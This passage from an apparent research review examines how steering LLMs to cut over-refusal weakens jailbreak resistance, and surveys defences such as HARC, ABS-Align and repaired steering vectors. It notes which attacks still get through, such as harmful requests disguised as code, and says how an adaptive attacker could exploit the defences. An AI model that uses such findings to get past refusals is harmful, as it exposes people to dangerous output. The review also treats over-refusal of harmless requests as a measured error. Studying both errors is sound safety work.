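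Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a force multiplier for jailbreaks. Their automated attack, which keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's replies, succeeded 71% to 77% of the time against the original models and 81% to 94% of the time against the compliance-steered ones. For Llama 3, the rise was about 10 points, compared with 36.5 points on plain requests. The attack already succeeded so often against the original models that there was little room for a larger rise, but these figures do not show that combining steering with jailbreaks does more harm than their separate effects would suggest.

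### The first tokens and the safety margin

Xiong and colleagues argue that steering does most of its damage at the start of the reply. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a reply y to a request x is

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens).

A reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, so a steering vector that makes an opening apology less likely can change the whole reply, even if it has little direct effect on the words that follow.

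To test this, the researchers collected 125 harmful replies from another model and fed them token by token to the original and steered models. At each position, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, then quickly settled at a lower level. JSON steering produced the same pattern.

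The divergence measures how much the predictions changed, not whether refusal became less likely. To show that it did, the researchers rely on sample replies, in which the steered models opened with agreement or the beginning of a JSON structure. Together, the divergence and the replies make a reasonable case. They also fit Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting the words that usually begin a refusal.

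In the second part of the explanation, Xiong and colleagues treat the safety check on the request itself as a threshold on a score ⟨w, h⟩, because a simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations. They derive the same loss of safety margin as in the single-boundary view.

The researchers illustrated the loss with a two-dimensional map of activations from a late layer, on which a line separated harmful from harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But the map was made with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts distances. The researchers also compared steered harmful requests with unsteered harmless ones, although steering would have moved the harmless requests too. JSON steering moved almost as many points across the line as compliance steering, yet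 it led to far fewer harmful answers in every model. Measuring the change in ⟨w, h⟩ directly would have been a better test.

A reply inversion test could show whether the steered models judge the requests less harmful or are merely less inclined to refuse them.

### Is the damage specific to refusal?

Steering Llama 3 towards JSON output raised its attack success rate on plain requests from 2% to 20%, even though JSON has nothing to do with refusal or harm. The format may be part of the reason, because it makes the model start its reply with a bracket, which prevents it from opening with an apology. But steering towards personality traits, which imposes no format, can also weaken safety.

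*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examined steering vectors for nine traits and behaviours in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tests used 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple attack templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Changes on plain requests were typically below 15 points, so the largest effects again came from requests inside the attack templates.

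A trait's meaning was a poor guide to how steering towards it would affect jailbreaks. Steering towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but so did steering towards self-awareness. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or cooperation with other AI systems made attacks less successful.

The vector's angle to the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues compared how steeply attack success rose with steering strength with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Under one of the attack templates, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against refusal and less often with vectors that pointed towards it. The smallest model showed no such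 relationship under that template, though it did on plain requests and under the other template. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors.

The threshold formula predicts this. The inner product ⟨w, v⟩ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Steering with a trait vector that points partly against refusal therefore lowers every request's refusal score, whatever trait the vector represents.

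False refusals moved in the opposite direction, as expected if the two errors share a boundary. In the Qwen models, stronger steering towards self-awareness reduced false refusals, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them, even though neither steering vector came from data about refusal.

Li and colleagues then removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector before steering with it. If the overlap explained everything, attack success should have stayed at its original level. Instead, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so this single direction accounts for a surprisingly small part of the damage, given the correlations. Vectors that overlap with the measured refusal direction may also overlap with other directions that affect refusal, or later layers may recreate the removed component.

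Li and Kasneci (2026), two of the same researchers, found a pattern that a single linear score cannot produce. In their follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they steered three models along three traits and tested them on plain requests and six kinds of attack. The average attack success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% in Qwen 7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% in Qwen 14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama 8B.

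In the Qwen models, steering away from the traits mostly made attacks less successful. In Llama, steering in either direction could make them more successful. At the greatest strength, one template attack's success rate rose by 36.7 points when the researchers added the vectors and by 13.2 points when they subtracted them. If adding αv lowers a linear score, subtracting it must raise the score by the same amount, so something else must have weakened the model's refusals. Subtracting the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, also increased Llama's false refusals on XSTest by about six points. Although the attack results are averages over the three traits, together these findings suggest that steering can make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

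### Truthfulness, random directions and a missing comparison

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a similar side effect when they steered Llama 3 8B towards truthfulness. They trained a small add-on to the model to give false answers, took the direction it learned, and steered the model the opposite way. Mild steering raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 14.4% to 15.6%. It also raised attack success on two sets of harmful requests, from 0.8% to 2.2% on AdvBench and from 0.3% to 2.8% on StrongReject. The strongest steering raised accuracy to 26.1% and attack success to 74.8% on AdvBench and 66.5% on StrongReject.

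Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, that they found were involved in both false answers and refusals. They identified these heads by switching each one off and measuring how the probabilities of different replies changed. Suppressing the 20 heads with the most overlap between the two roles made the model answer many more harmful requests. However, the very high attack success rates came only with strong steering, which may disrupt a model in ways largely unrelated to truthfulness.

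Goyal and Daumé found a comparable weakness in a task without harmful requests. They steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models did so more often and still answered well without a passage, but they became easier to mislead with irrelevant passages. The larger Llama's accuracy with irrelevant passages fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. Steering may therefore tend to fail on inputs unlike those used to build and tune it, even when it doesn't target refusal.

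Xiong and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which steering in random directions was enough to break a model's safety. So when steering against over-refusal weakens resistance to jailbreaks, some of the loss may come from simply disturbing the model's activations, and the rest from making the model less inclined to refuse.

Goyal and Daumé's experiment cannot show whether safety fell because steering reduced over-refusal or because it disturbed the activations, since it did not include random or unrelated vectors that disturbed them by the same amount. If such vectors caused nearly the same loss without reducing false refusals, most of the apparent trade-off would be a side effect of steering. The results for the supervised vector give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the larger Llama, it reduced safety on jailbroken requests by almost two-thirds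 as much as the worst method did, even though the model refused more of OR-Bench-Hard than before.

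## Can steering be made to change one error and not the other?

Steering would do less damage if a developer could find a direction that controls false refusals without affecting jailbreak resistance. The single direction Arditi and colleagues found controls refusal as a whole. Later studies have found several refusal directions, and one of them might be more selective.

### More than one refusal direction

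Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones, with as little change as possible to its other replies.

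They then looked for whole regions of such directions. If b₁, …, bₙ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the region they call a concept cone contains every vector

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Negative values would reverse a refusal vector and so weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

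Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one at an early layer changes what later layers compute. The researchers found that removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in the later layers, and the reverse also held. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

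Researchers found several refusal directions in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The more of them they removed together, the more harmful requests the model answered, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. It doesn't show that steering can change one error and not the other, because the researchers chose every direction for its effect on refusal in general. Two directions can be independent of each other while each affects both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests.

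Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found directions with narrower roles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse several kinds of jailbreak and fitted a linear map, Wx + b, from each activation x before training to the corresponding activation afterwards. The main components of W − I, where I is the identity matrix, represent the main changes from training. One dominant component predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it ended the refusals the model had learned. Smaller components responded to features such as role-play or a hypothetical setting. When one of these was removed, the model stopped refusing attacks that rely on imaginary scenarios but still refused the other kinds.

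So a direction can affect some refusals and not others. This one separates one style of attack from another, but a developer needs to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model treats an imaginary scenario as a reason to refuse, removing the direction would probably help people who want harmless fiction, but it also lets the attack through. Pan and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the model spurious correlations of this kind. Attacks reworded to avoid the learned cues still succeeded 42% of the time after the model had trained on 80 examples of them, compared with at most 12% for each of the other four classes of attack after the same amount of training.

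### Eleven directions, nearly the same trade-off

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether different directions give different trade-offs. It estimated eleven directions by difference of means, using prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. One direction came from harmless XSTest questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

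The researchers then added each direction to the activations of three models. They chose 200 test prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. The table shows the results for five directions. The first figure in each cell is the share of prompts the model refused out of those it should refuse, and the second is the share of harmless prompts it refused.

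| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Over-refused questions | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 96%, 100% |
| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 98%, 97% | 92%, 90% | 97%, 100% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 96%, 93% | 97%, 93% | 97%, 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

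Proper refusals never exceeded false refusals by more than seven points. These steering strengths would hide most differences between directions, because a model that refuses nearly everything gives the same result whichever vector was used. But the curves were also similar at lower strengths, so the trade-off seems nearly the same for every direction. The wording of the refusals varied more. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and directions from harmful requests produced moral or legal objections.

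Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing the one estimated from over-refused questions ended 73.5% of proper refusals in Qwen, 32.9% in Llama and only 4.0% in Gemma. The Gemma figure is weak evidence that the two errors can be separated, because removing any one of the eleven directions had little effect on that model, and the figure does not show how many false refusals ended. When Joad and colleagues estimated a single direction from all eleven sets of prompts together and removed it, 69.5% to 87.1% of proper refusals ended, depending on the model. The different kinds of refusal evidently share a large component.

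### Why different directions can act as one control

A shared component is enough to explain how directions that look different can have the same effect. Suppose that each refusal direction is

vᵢ = c + uᵢ,

where c is common to all of them, each uᵢ is specific to one kind of refusal, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. If c and the uᵢ have equal lengths, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. If the decision to refuse depends only on the activation's component along c, adding any of the vᵢ changes that decision by exactly the same amount. The uᵢ could still affect the wording.

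Joad and colleagues found some support for this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features. A small set of features was active in all eleven kinds of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few. Steering with the ten features most associated with a given kind of refusal again raised both proper and false refusals.

The threshold formula also shows why removing a direction can give different results from adding one. Adding a vector shifts every request's score ⟨w, h⟩ equally, however many directions a researcher can choose from. Removing v, if v has length 1, changes the score by

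−⟨w, v⟩⟨v, h⟩,

which depends on the activation h, so removal can affect one request more than another. Wang and colleagues' orthogonal method, which works by removal, was indeed quite selective on plain requests, although it failed on jailbroken ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues report a result that does not fit a purely linear score. On XSTest, their optimised direction led to more refusals of harmful requests than the difference-of-means direction did at any given level of false refusals. If adding a vector shifted all scores equally, no direction could do better than another. The later layers must therefore process the two vectors differently, and optimisation can exploit this to some extent. However, XSTest's harmful questions are undisguised, so the result does not show that steering with the optimised direction also improves resistance to jailbreaks.

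### How the wording of refusals shapes the geometry

A single dominant direction may partly result from how developers write refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2, an open one-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from successive stages of training. The base model rarely refused and had no direction whose removal made much difference. Such a direction appeared after the first stage of fine-tuning on example replies.

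Labunets measured how widely refusal spreads over different directions with the stable rank. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, this is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and k if it is spread equally over k directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal in the training data, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is therefore 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 16 if the refusals begin with 16 equally common tokens. Training changes the activations according to these target tokens, so repetitive openings should concentrate the changes along few directions.

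To test this, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. For each number of opening tokens, Labunets used the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave the activations a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction ended fewer refusals.

The chemistry questions were harmless, and the experiment involved one very small model. Labunets also tested only the removal of one vector, so an operator who removed several might still succeed. Varied openings could give a model more ways to refuse the same requests without making it better at choosing which to refuse. Still, the result suggests that the geometry of today's models may not be a fixed property of refusal. Liu and colleagues blamed the same repetitiveness for over-refusal, so it would be worth measuring both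 false refusals and jailbreaks after this kind of training.

### Steering only some requests

If adding a fixed vector affects every request, a developer can instead let the steering depend on the request:

h' = h + g(h)αv,

where g(h) is a signal computed from the activation. Three methods do this in different ways.

SCANS (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) aims to reduce over-refusal. It adds a short agreeable reply after the request and compares the resulting change in the model's activations with the typical change for known harmful requests. If the two changes are similar, it steers the model towards refusal; otherwise, it steers the model away from it.

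Conditional activation steering (CAST; Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) adds a refusal vector only if the activation's similarity to a condition vector passes a threshold. The condition vector represents a category such as harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues used CAST's procedure to build their compliance vector but applied it to every request, so the losses they found are not evidence against the conditional version.

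AlphaSteer, which Sheng, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no explicit threshold. It replaces h with h + λΔh, where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix learned so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones. The first requirement is called the null-space constraint because the null space of a set of activations consists of the directions in which they have no component. Suppose that activations have two entries and the second is always 0 for harmless requests. Then the first entry must have no effect on Δh, and the push towards refusal is proportional to the second. A harmful request at (3, 2) gets ten times the push of a jailbroken one at (3, 0.2).

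Pseudo-harmful requests complicate this because one at (3, 1) would get half the push of the plain harmful request. The developer could include such requests among the harmless examples, but then the second entry would no longer lie in the null space, and the method could no longer detect harmful requests unless some other entry distinguished them.

If the signal fails to detect a jailbreak, the effect depends on what the method does with requests that look harmless. CAST and AlphaSteer don't steer them, so the attack is no more likely to succeed than it would be without steering. SCANS steers them towards compliance, so the attack becomes more likely to succeed. However, the safer design only adds refusals, so it cannot reduce the over-refusal the model already has.

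The earlier threshold example shows how much the signal's accuracy matters. With τ = 1, the model answered 16% of jailbroken requests. Suppose that steering raises or lowers a request's score by 1, and that a jailbreak's score does not affect its chance of fooling the signal.

| Jailbreaks that fool the signal | Attack success if other requests are left alone | Attack success if other requests are steered towards refusal |
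|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 2% |
| 25% | 24% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 26% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Steering in both directions, as SCANS does, reduces attack success as long as the signal misclassifies fewer than about 29% of jailbreaks as harmless. Above that share, steering makes the model easier to jailbreak. A signal that wrongly flagged one in ten pseudo-harmful requests would still cut false refusals on them from 69% to 37%. So a fairly good signal could reduce both errors at once, but only for attacks on which it remains accurate.

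There is little evidence on how well steering handles unfamiliar attacks. The main tests of SCANS and CAST used plain harmful requests, which are the easiest for such a signal to recognise. Sheng, Shen and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on several classes of jailbreak, including role-play and optimised suffixes, but it did slightly worse than no steering in Zhang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar datasets. Wang and colleagues' classifiers also failed on new datasets, so any method that reads harmfulness from activations may have the same problem.

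### Removing the part of a vector that weakens safety

Li and Kasneci try to repair the steering vector itself, in work published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They look for a direction r of length 1 such that removing it from the steering vector v restores the model's safety and preserves the vector's intended effect. The repaired vector is

v* = v − r(r · v),

rescaled to the original length of v. They call the method CAST as well, although it is unrelated to Lee, Padhi and colleagues' method.

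They find r by minimising the loss of refusals on harmful requests, subject to two constraints. Replies on the steered trait must stay close to those under the original vector, and false refusals must not rise above those of the unsteered model. They measure refusal by the probabilities of words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of the reply. Each constraint has a weight that rises during training when the model violates it and falls when the model satisfies it.

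The harmful training requests were either plain or placed inside one of three attack templates. The harmless ones were 1,000 pseudo-harmful requests from OR-Bench-Hard. Li and Kasneci tested the vectors on three classes of attack not used in training. The table shows the change in attack success, in percentage points relative to the unsteered model, averaged over vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The first figure in each cell is for the original vectors and the second is for the repaired ones.

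| Unseen attack | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | +5.6, −10.5 | +16.9, +0.7 | +12.4, +1.9 |
| Automatically evolved prompts | +16.2, −19.2 | +36.7, +2.5 | +14.3, +0.1 |
| Repeated rewriting | +5.5, +1.4 | +8.0, +2.1 | +8.2, +1.5 |

This is the best evidence so far that a repair to steering can also work against new attacks. With the repaired vectors, average attack success over all seven test conditions was 15.7% in Qwen 7B (24.5% without steering), 7.5% in Qwen 14B (9.0% without) and 2.3% in Llama (1.5% without). Removing the ordinary refusal direction from the vectors helped much less. The repaired vectors also kept most of their intended effect, and in many cases strengthened it.

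However, none of the six steering vectors that Li and Kasneci examined was meant to reduce over-refusal. Their results show that a developer can separate damage to safety from an effect such as shorter answers or more self-aware replies. It may be much harder to separate that damage from an increased willingness to answer, since the willingness could be what causes the damage.

The Llama results give some reason to think so. Before the repair, the three main vectors happened to reduce false refusals on XSTest by 5.6, 2.4 and 4.4 points. Afterwards, two of them still reduced false refusals, by 1.8 and 0.2 points, and the third increased them by 0.2. On average, the repair removed about 85% of the reduction in false refusals and over 90% of the rise in attack success. The 5.6 figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 1.8 for the same vector, but even with the lower figure,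 the repair removed about four-fifths of the reduction.

The two effects may still be separable, because the constraint only prevented false refusals from rising above the unsteered level and did not require the optimisation to preserve an incidental reduction. Relaxing the constraints shows how readily one error can be traded for the other. For Llama's corrigibility vector, attack success under the full method was 1.6 points above the unsteered level. Without the limit on false refusals, it was only 0.2 points above, but false refusals rose by 13.2 points. Without either constraint, attack success was 0.7 points below the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50.4 points.

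To work fully, the repair also has to be learned separately for each vector. When the researchers averaged the directions learned for the three main traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector in Qwen 7B, the rise in attack success shrank from 10.6 to 4.7 points. When they used a direction learned for that vector, attack success fell by 5.5 points.

### Mixing refusals into the data behind the vector

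Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler, preliminary fix for compliance steering. Their original vector came only from harmless instructions. For the new version, STEER-BIND, they used 50 harmless instructions with compliant replies and 50 plain harmful requests with refusals. They extracted the main direction in the activations as before.

| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Success of an adaptive attack |
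|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance steering | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| STEER-BIND | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The data used to build the vector did not include the adaptive attack from the main experiments, so this tests the vector on an unfamiliar attack, though on only one attack and one model. STEER-BIND avoided nearly all the damage that compliance steering caused, but it reduced false refusals by only one ordinary request in a hundred. A vector with almost no effect would have produced much the same results.

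Goyal and Daumé included refusals of plain harmful requests in their steering examples, but this did little to protect the models from jailbreaks.

### What would count as independent control

To show independent control, a method must reduce false refusals on pseudo-harmful requests by a useful amount, because a method that barely changes the model will seem safe. The developer then needs to compare the attack success rate with the rate that moving the threshold alone would produce. Suppose that a model refuses 30% of pseudo-harmful requests and answers 20% of jailbroken ones. By the signal detection formulas, lowering false refusals to 10% by moving the threshold alone would raise attack success to about 47%. If attack success stayed near 20%, the developer would have reduced one error without increasing the other. If it rose to 35%, the method would be better than ordinary steering, but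 the two errors would still be linked.

A developer should also be able to reduce attack success without increasing false refusals. The attacks used to test this should include classes that played no part in building or tuning the method. If the steering depends on the request, at least some attacks should be adapted to the complete system, because an attacker who can fool the signal that controls the steering does not need to defeat the model's refusals in any other way. The test should also include the comparison with random vectors that Goyal and Daumé's experiment lacked.

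Li and Kasneci's method could be tested this way with one change to its objective. The optimisation would restore refusal of jailbroken requests while preserving a vector's ability to make the model answer pseudo-harmful ones, rather than preserving a personality trait. If no direction r could do both, even with jailbreaks in the training data, that would be strong evidence that a fixed steering vector cannot control the two errors separately.

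## Can training reduce both errors at once?

Training can change how a model represents different requests, which a fixed steering vector can't do, so it has a better chance of reducing both errors. A new method that leaves a model with fewer false refusals and fewer successful attacks than an older one offers a better trade-off, but the trade-off may still exist. To show that it no longer does, researchers would have to vary the new method's settings and find that they could keep reducing either error without increasing the other.

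### How HARC trains recognition and refusal together

The training method in *HARC*, published in July 2026, starts from a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, taken at the same prompt positions that Zhao and colleagues used. The researchers estimated both from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. They then computed a second pair from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. In this pair, the harmfulness direction is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless replies, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies.

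Harmfulness and refusal separate in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but the two harmfulness directions still point roughly the same way, as do the two refusal directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two request directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the model. HARC trains up to four layers where the separation is clearest, because a model can represent harm there without moving towards refusal.

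The reply directions are useful because some attacks hide the harm only at first. Persona attacks lowered only the request's refusal signal, rewording attacks lowered only its harmfulness signal, and attacks disguised as code lowered both. With the persona and rewording attacks, both signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful reply, which the researchers think is too late for it to change course. The rewording attacks are hard to explain with the single-boundary view, because the model answered even though the refusal direction was active.

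HARC uses a hinge loss, which penalises a signal only while it is on the wrong side of a limit. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the request's activations and its two directions. The losses are

L(harmful) = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

L(harmless) = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref).

If a harmful request has a harmfulness signal (p_harm) of 0.6 and a refusal signal (p_ref) of 0.1, much like a persona attack, its loss is 0 for harmfulness and 0.4 for refusal. Training therefore raises the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal unchanged. A harmless request with the same values would have a loss of 0.7, and training would lower both signals. HARC applies the same losses to the reply.

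The objective has two more terms. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on harmless conversations, which keeps ordinary behaviour close to what it was. The researchers gave this term ten times the weight of each of the others.

HARC stands for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling", but these formulas give each signal its own target, independent of the other signal, so any link between them has to emerge during training. The two request directions became more closely aligned in the trained layers. The activations for persona and rewording attacks, which were not in the training data, also moved towards those for plain harmful requests.

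### Fewer attacks and fewer false refusals

The researchers tested four classes of attack: rewording, persuasion, nested fiction and code. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. Their "attack success rate" is therefore an average harmfulness score, not the share of requests that succeeded. A value of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every reply gave only general information or a warning.

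HARC was compared with several other training methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests that HARC used. Circuit Breakers diverts the model's activations when it processes harmful material, RepBend pushes activations away from unsafe states, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one of two replies. CoCoNot, like XSTest, measures false refusals.

| Training | Llama 8B: attacks | XSTest | CoCoNot | Qwen 7B: attacks | XSTest | CoCoNot |
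|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.275 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.409 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.081 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.221 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.805 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.042 |

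HARC reduced attack success by nearly 80% in both models and false refusals on XSTest by about 70%. On CoCoNot, false refusals rose slightly in Llama and fell in Qwen. If we treat the attack scores as rates, lowering Llama's attack success to 0.092 by moving only its refusal threshold would have raised false refusals on XSTest to about 47%. With HARC, the rate was 3.5%. DPO's results were close to those expected from moving only the threshold.

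The comparison may overstate HARC's advantage, because the alternatives could probably have done better. The researchers' reimplementation of RepBend cut Qwen's score on a conversation benchmark from 0.82 to 0.10, so the settings seem to have broken the model. The 3,000 examples for DPO all paired a preferred safe reply with a rejected unsafe one, so they did little to discourage refusals.

A fairer test is to add HARC's terms one at a time, using the same harmful requests throughout. The averages exclude the nested-fiction attack.

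| Terms in the loss | Llama: attacks | Llama: XSTest | Qwen: attacks | Qwen: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Refusals and divergence | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Also the request directions | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Also the reply directions instead | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| All terms | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The divergence term did most to reduce false refusals, but it let more attacks succeed. Adding the direction losses then cut attack success well below its level under refusal training alone, and the full method did this without bringing the false refusals back. This is good evidence that the direction losses improve the trade-off. The case for using both request and reply directions is weaker, because in Llama the request directions alone did almost as well as the full method, with a difference of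 about one question on XSTest.

In larger models, HARC reduced attack success but increased false refusals. In Llama-3.1-70B, attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064, while false refusals rose from 0.048 to 0.065 on XSTest and from 0.020 to 0.074 on CoCoNot. In Qwen2.5-72B, attack success fell from 0.523 to 0.148, while false refusals rose from 0.004 to 0.035 on XSTest and from 0.027 to 0.148 on CoCoNot. The CoCoNot increase in Qwen is more than fivefold, although the HARC paper describes over-refusal as close to its original level. Using the CoCoNot figures, d′ rises from about 1.8 to 3.0 in Llama but only from 1.9 to 2.1 in Qwen, so HARC seems mainly to have moved Qwen's refusal threshold.

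### Why attacks disguised as code still work

Attacks disguised as code account for more than three-quarters of HARC's remaining attack score in Llama 8B. HARC reduced the score for these attacks only from 0.350 to 0.290, while the scores for the other three attack classes fell to 0.06 or below. Even after training, the model's activations for requests disguised as code remain close to its activations for harmless requests.

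The researchers say that the loss gives almost no gradient for such requests, because their activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions. But for an activation h with cosine similarity p to a direction, the gradient of p has length

√(1 − p²) / ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This is greatest when p = 0, so the loss would push hardest on exactly these requests if they were in the training data. They were not. To the model they resemble harmless requests, for which HARC trains both signals to stay at or below zero.

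The researchers explain this better when they discuss the method's limits, saying that HARC can strengthen a model's existing recognition of harm but cannot create it. This partly confirms the separate-steps view, which predicts that the jailbreaks that still work after such a repair will be those that also lower the model's judgement of harm. However, HARC stopped most rewording attacks even though they lower that judgement at first, perhaps because the harm becomes clear in the reply.

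### Attackers who know about the defence

The researchers took their attack prompts from published collections, even for an attack that normally adjusts its wording in response to the target model's replies. None of the attacks was designed to defeat HARC. An attacker who knew how it worked could look for requests that keep both signals low, as code already does. The low scores therefore show resistance to known attacks but provide little evidence of resistance to attackers who adapt. One way to prepare for adaptive attackers would be to train against an attacker that also learns, as in *GPT-Red* (2026).

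People who can change the model's weights can undo HARC with a small amount of harmful training data, about as easily as they can undo ordinary fine-tuning. Circuit Breakers withstood more than twice as much harmful data. The researchers attribute both this weakness and HARC's low over-refusal to the narrowness of its changes. The weakness matters mainly for models whose weights are public, since users of a hosted chatbot can only send it prompts.

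### Spreading refusal across more of the model

ABS-Align, the method in *Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026), aims to make safety training harder to remove. Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's neurons. ABS-Align identifies these neurons and switches them off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to remain safe without them. It then switches them back on, so the model has both its original way of refusing and the one it learned during this training.

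The training uses DPO. For a request with a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β log[p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − β log[p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)] ),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply more strongly than it did originally. The researchers used 1,000 preference examples, 850 general instructions and 150 of XSTest's safe questions.

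They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests, each reworded in ten ways, including role-play and persuasion. The training data contained no such attacks.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | False refusals on XSTest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6%, 13.2% | 2%, 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3%, 17.8% | 5%, 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1%, 33.0% | 4%, 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8%, 27.2% | 3%, 1% |

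Both errors fell in two of the four models. The drop in attack success is large and consistent, but the evidence on over-refusal is much weaker. It comes from the 100 XSTest questions not used in training, so each percentage point is one question, and these questions closely resemble those the models had learned to answer. The original models also refused very few of them, which left little room for improvement.

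Circuit Breakers did about as well on Llama 3 8B, with 16.1% attack success and 4% false refusals, and its training also used XSTest questions. With another method, Deep Refusal, 21.8% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 48% of the harmless questions.

The researchers repeated the training on Gemma without switching off neurons, to check whether that step helped. False refusals were 7% without it and 4% with the full method, although the paper's text describes the difference the other way round. The full method was also much more resistant to an attack that disables neurons. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with reworded requests, so we can't tell how much of the jailbreak resistance comes from switching off neurons and how much from the DPO training itself.

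### Training on the difference between plain and disguised requests

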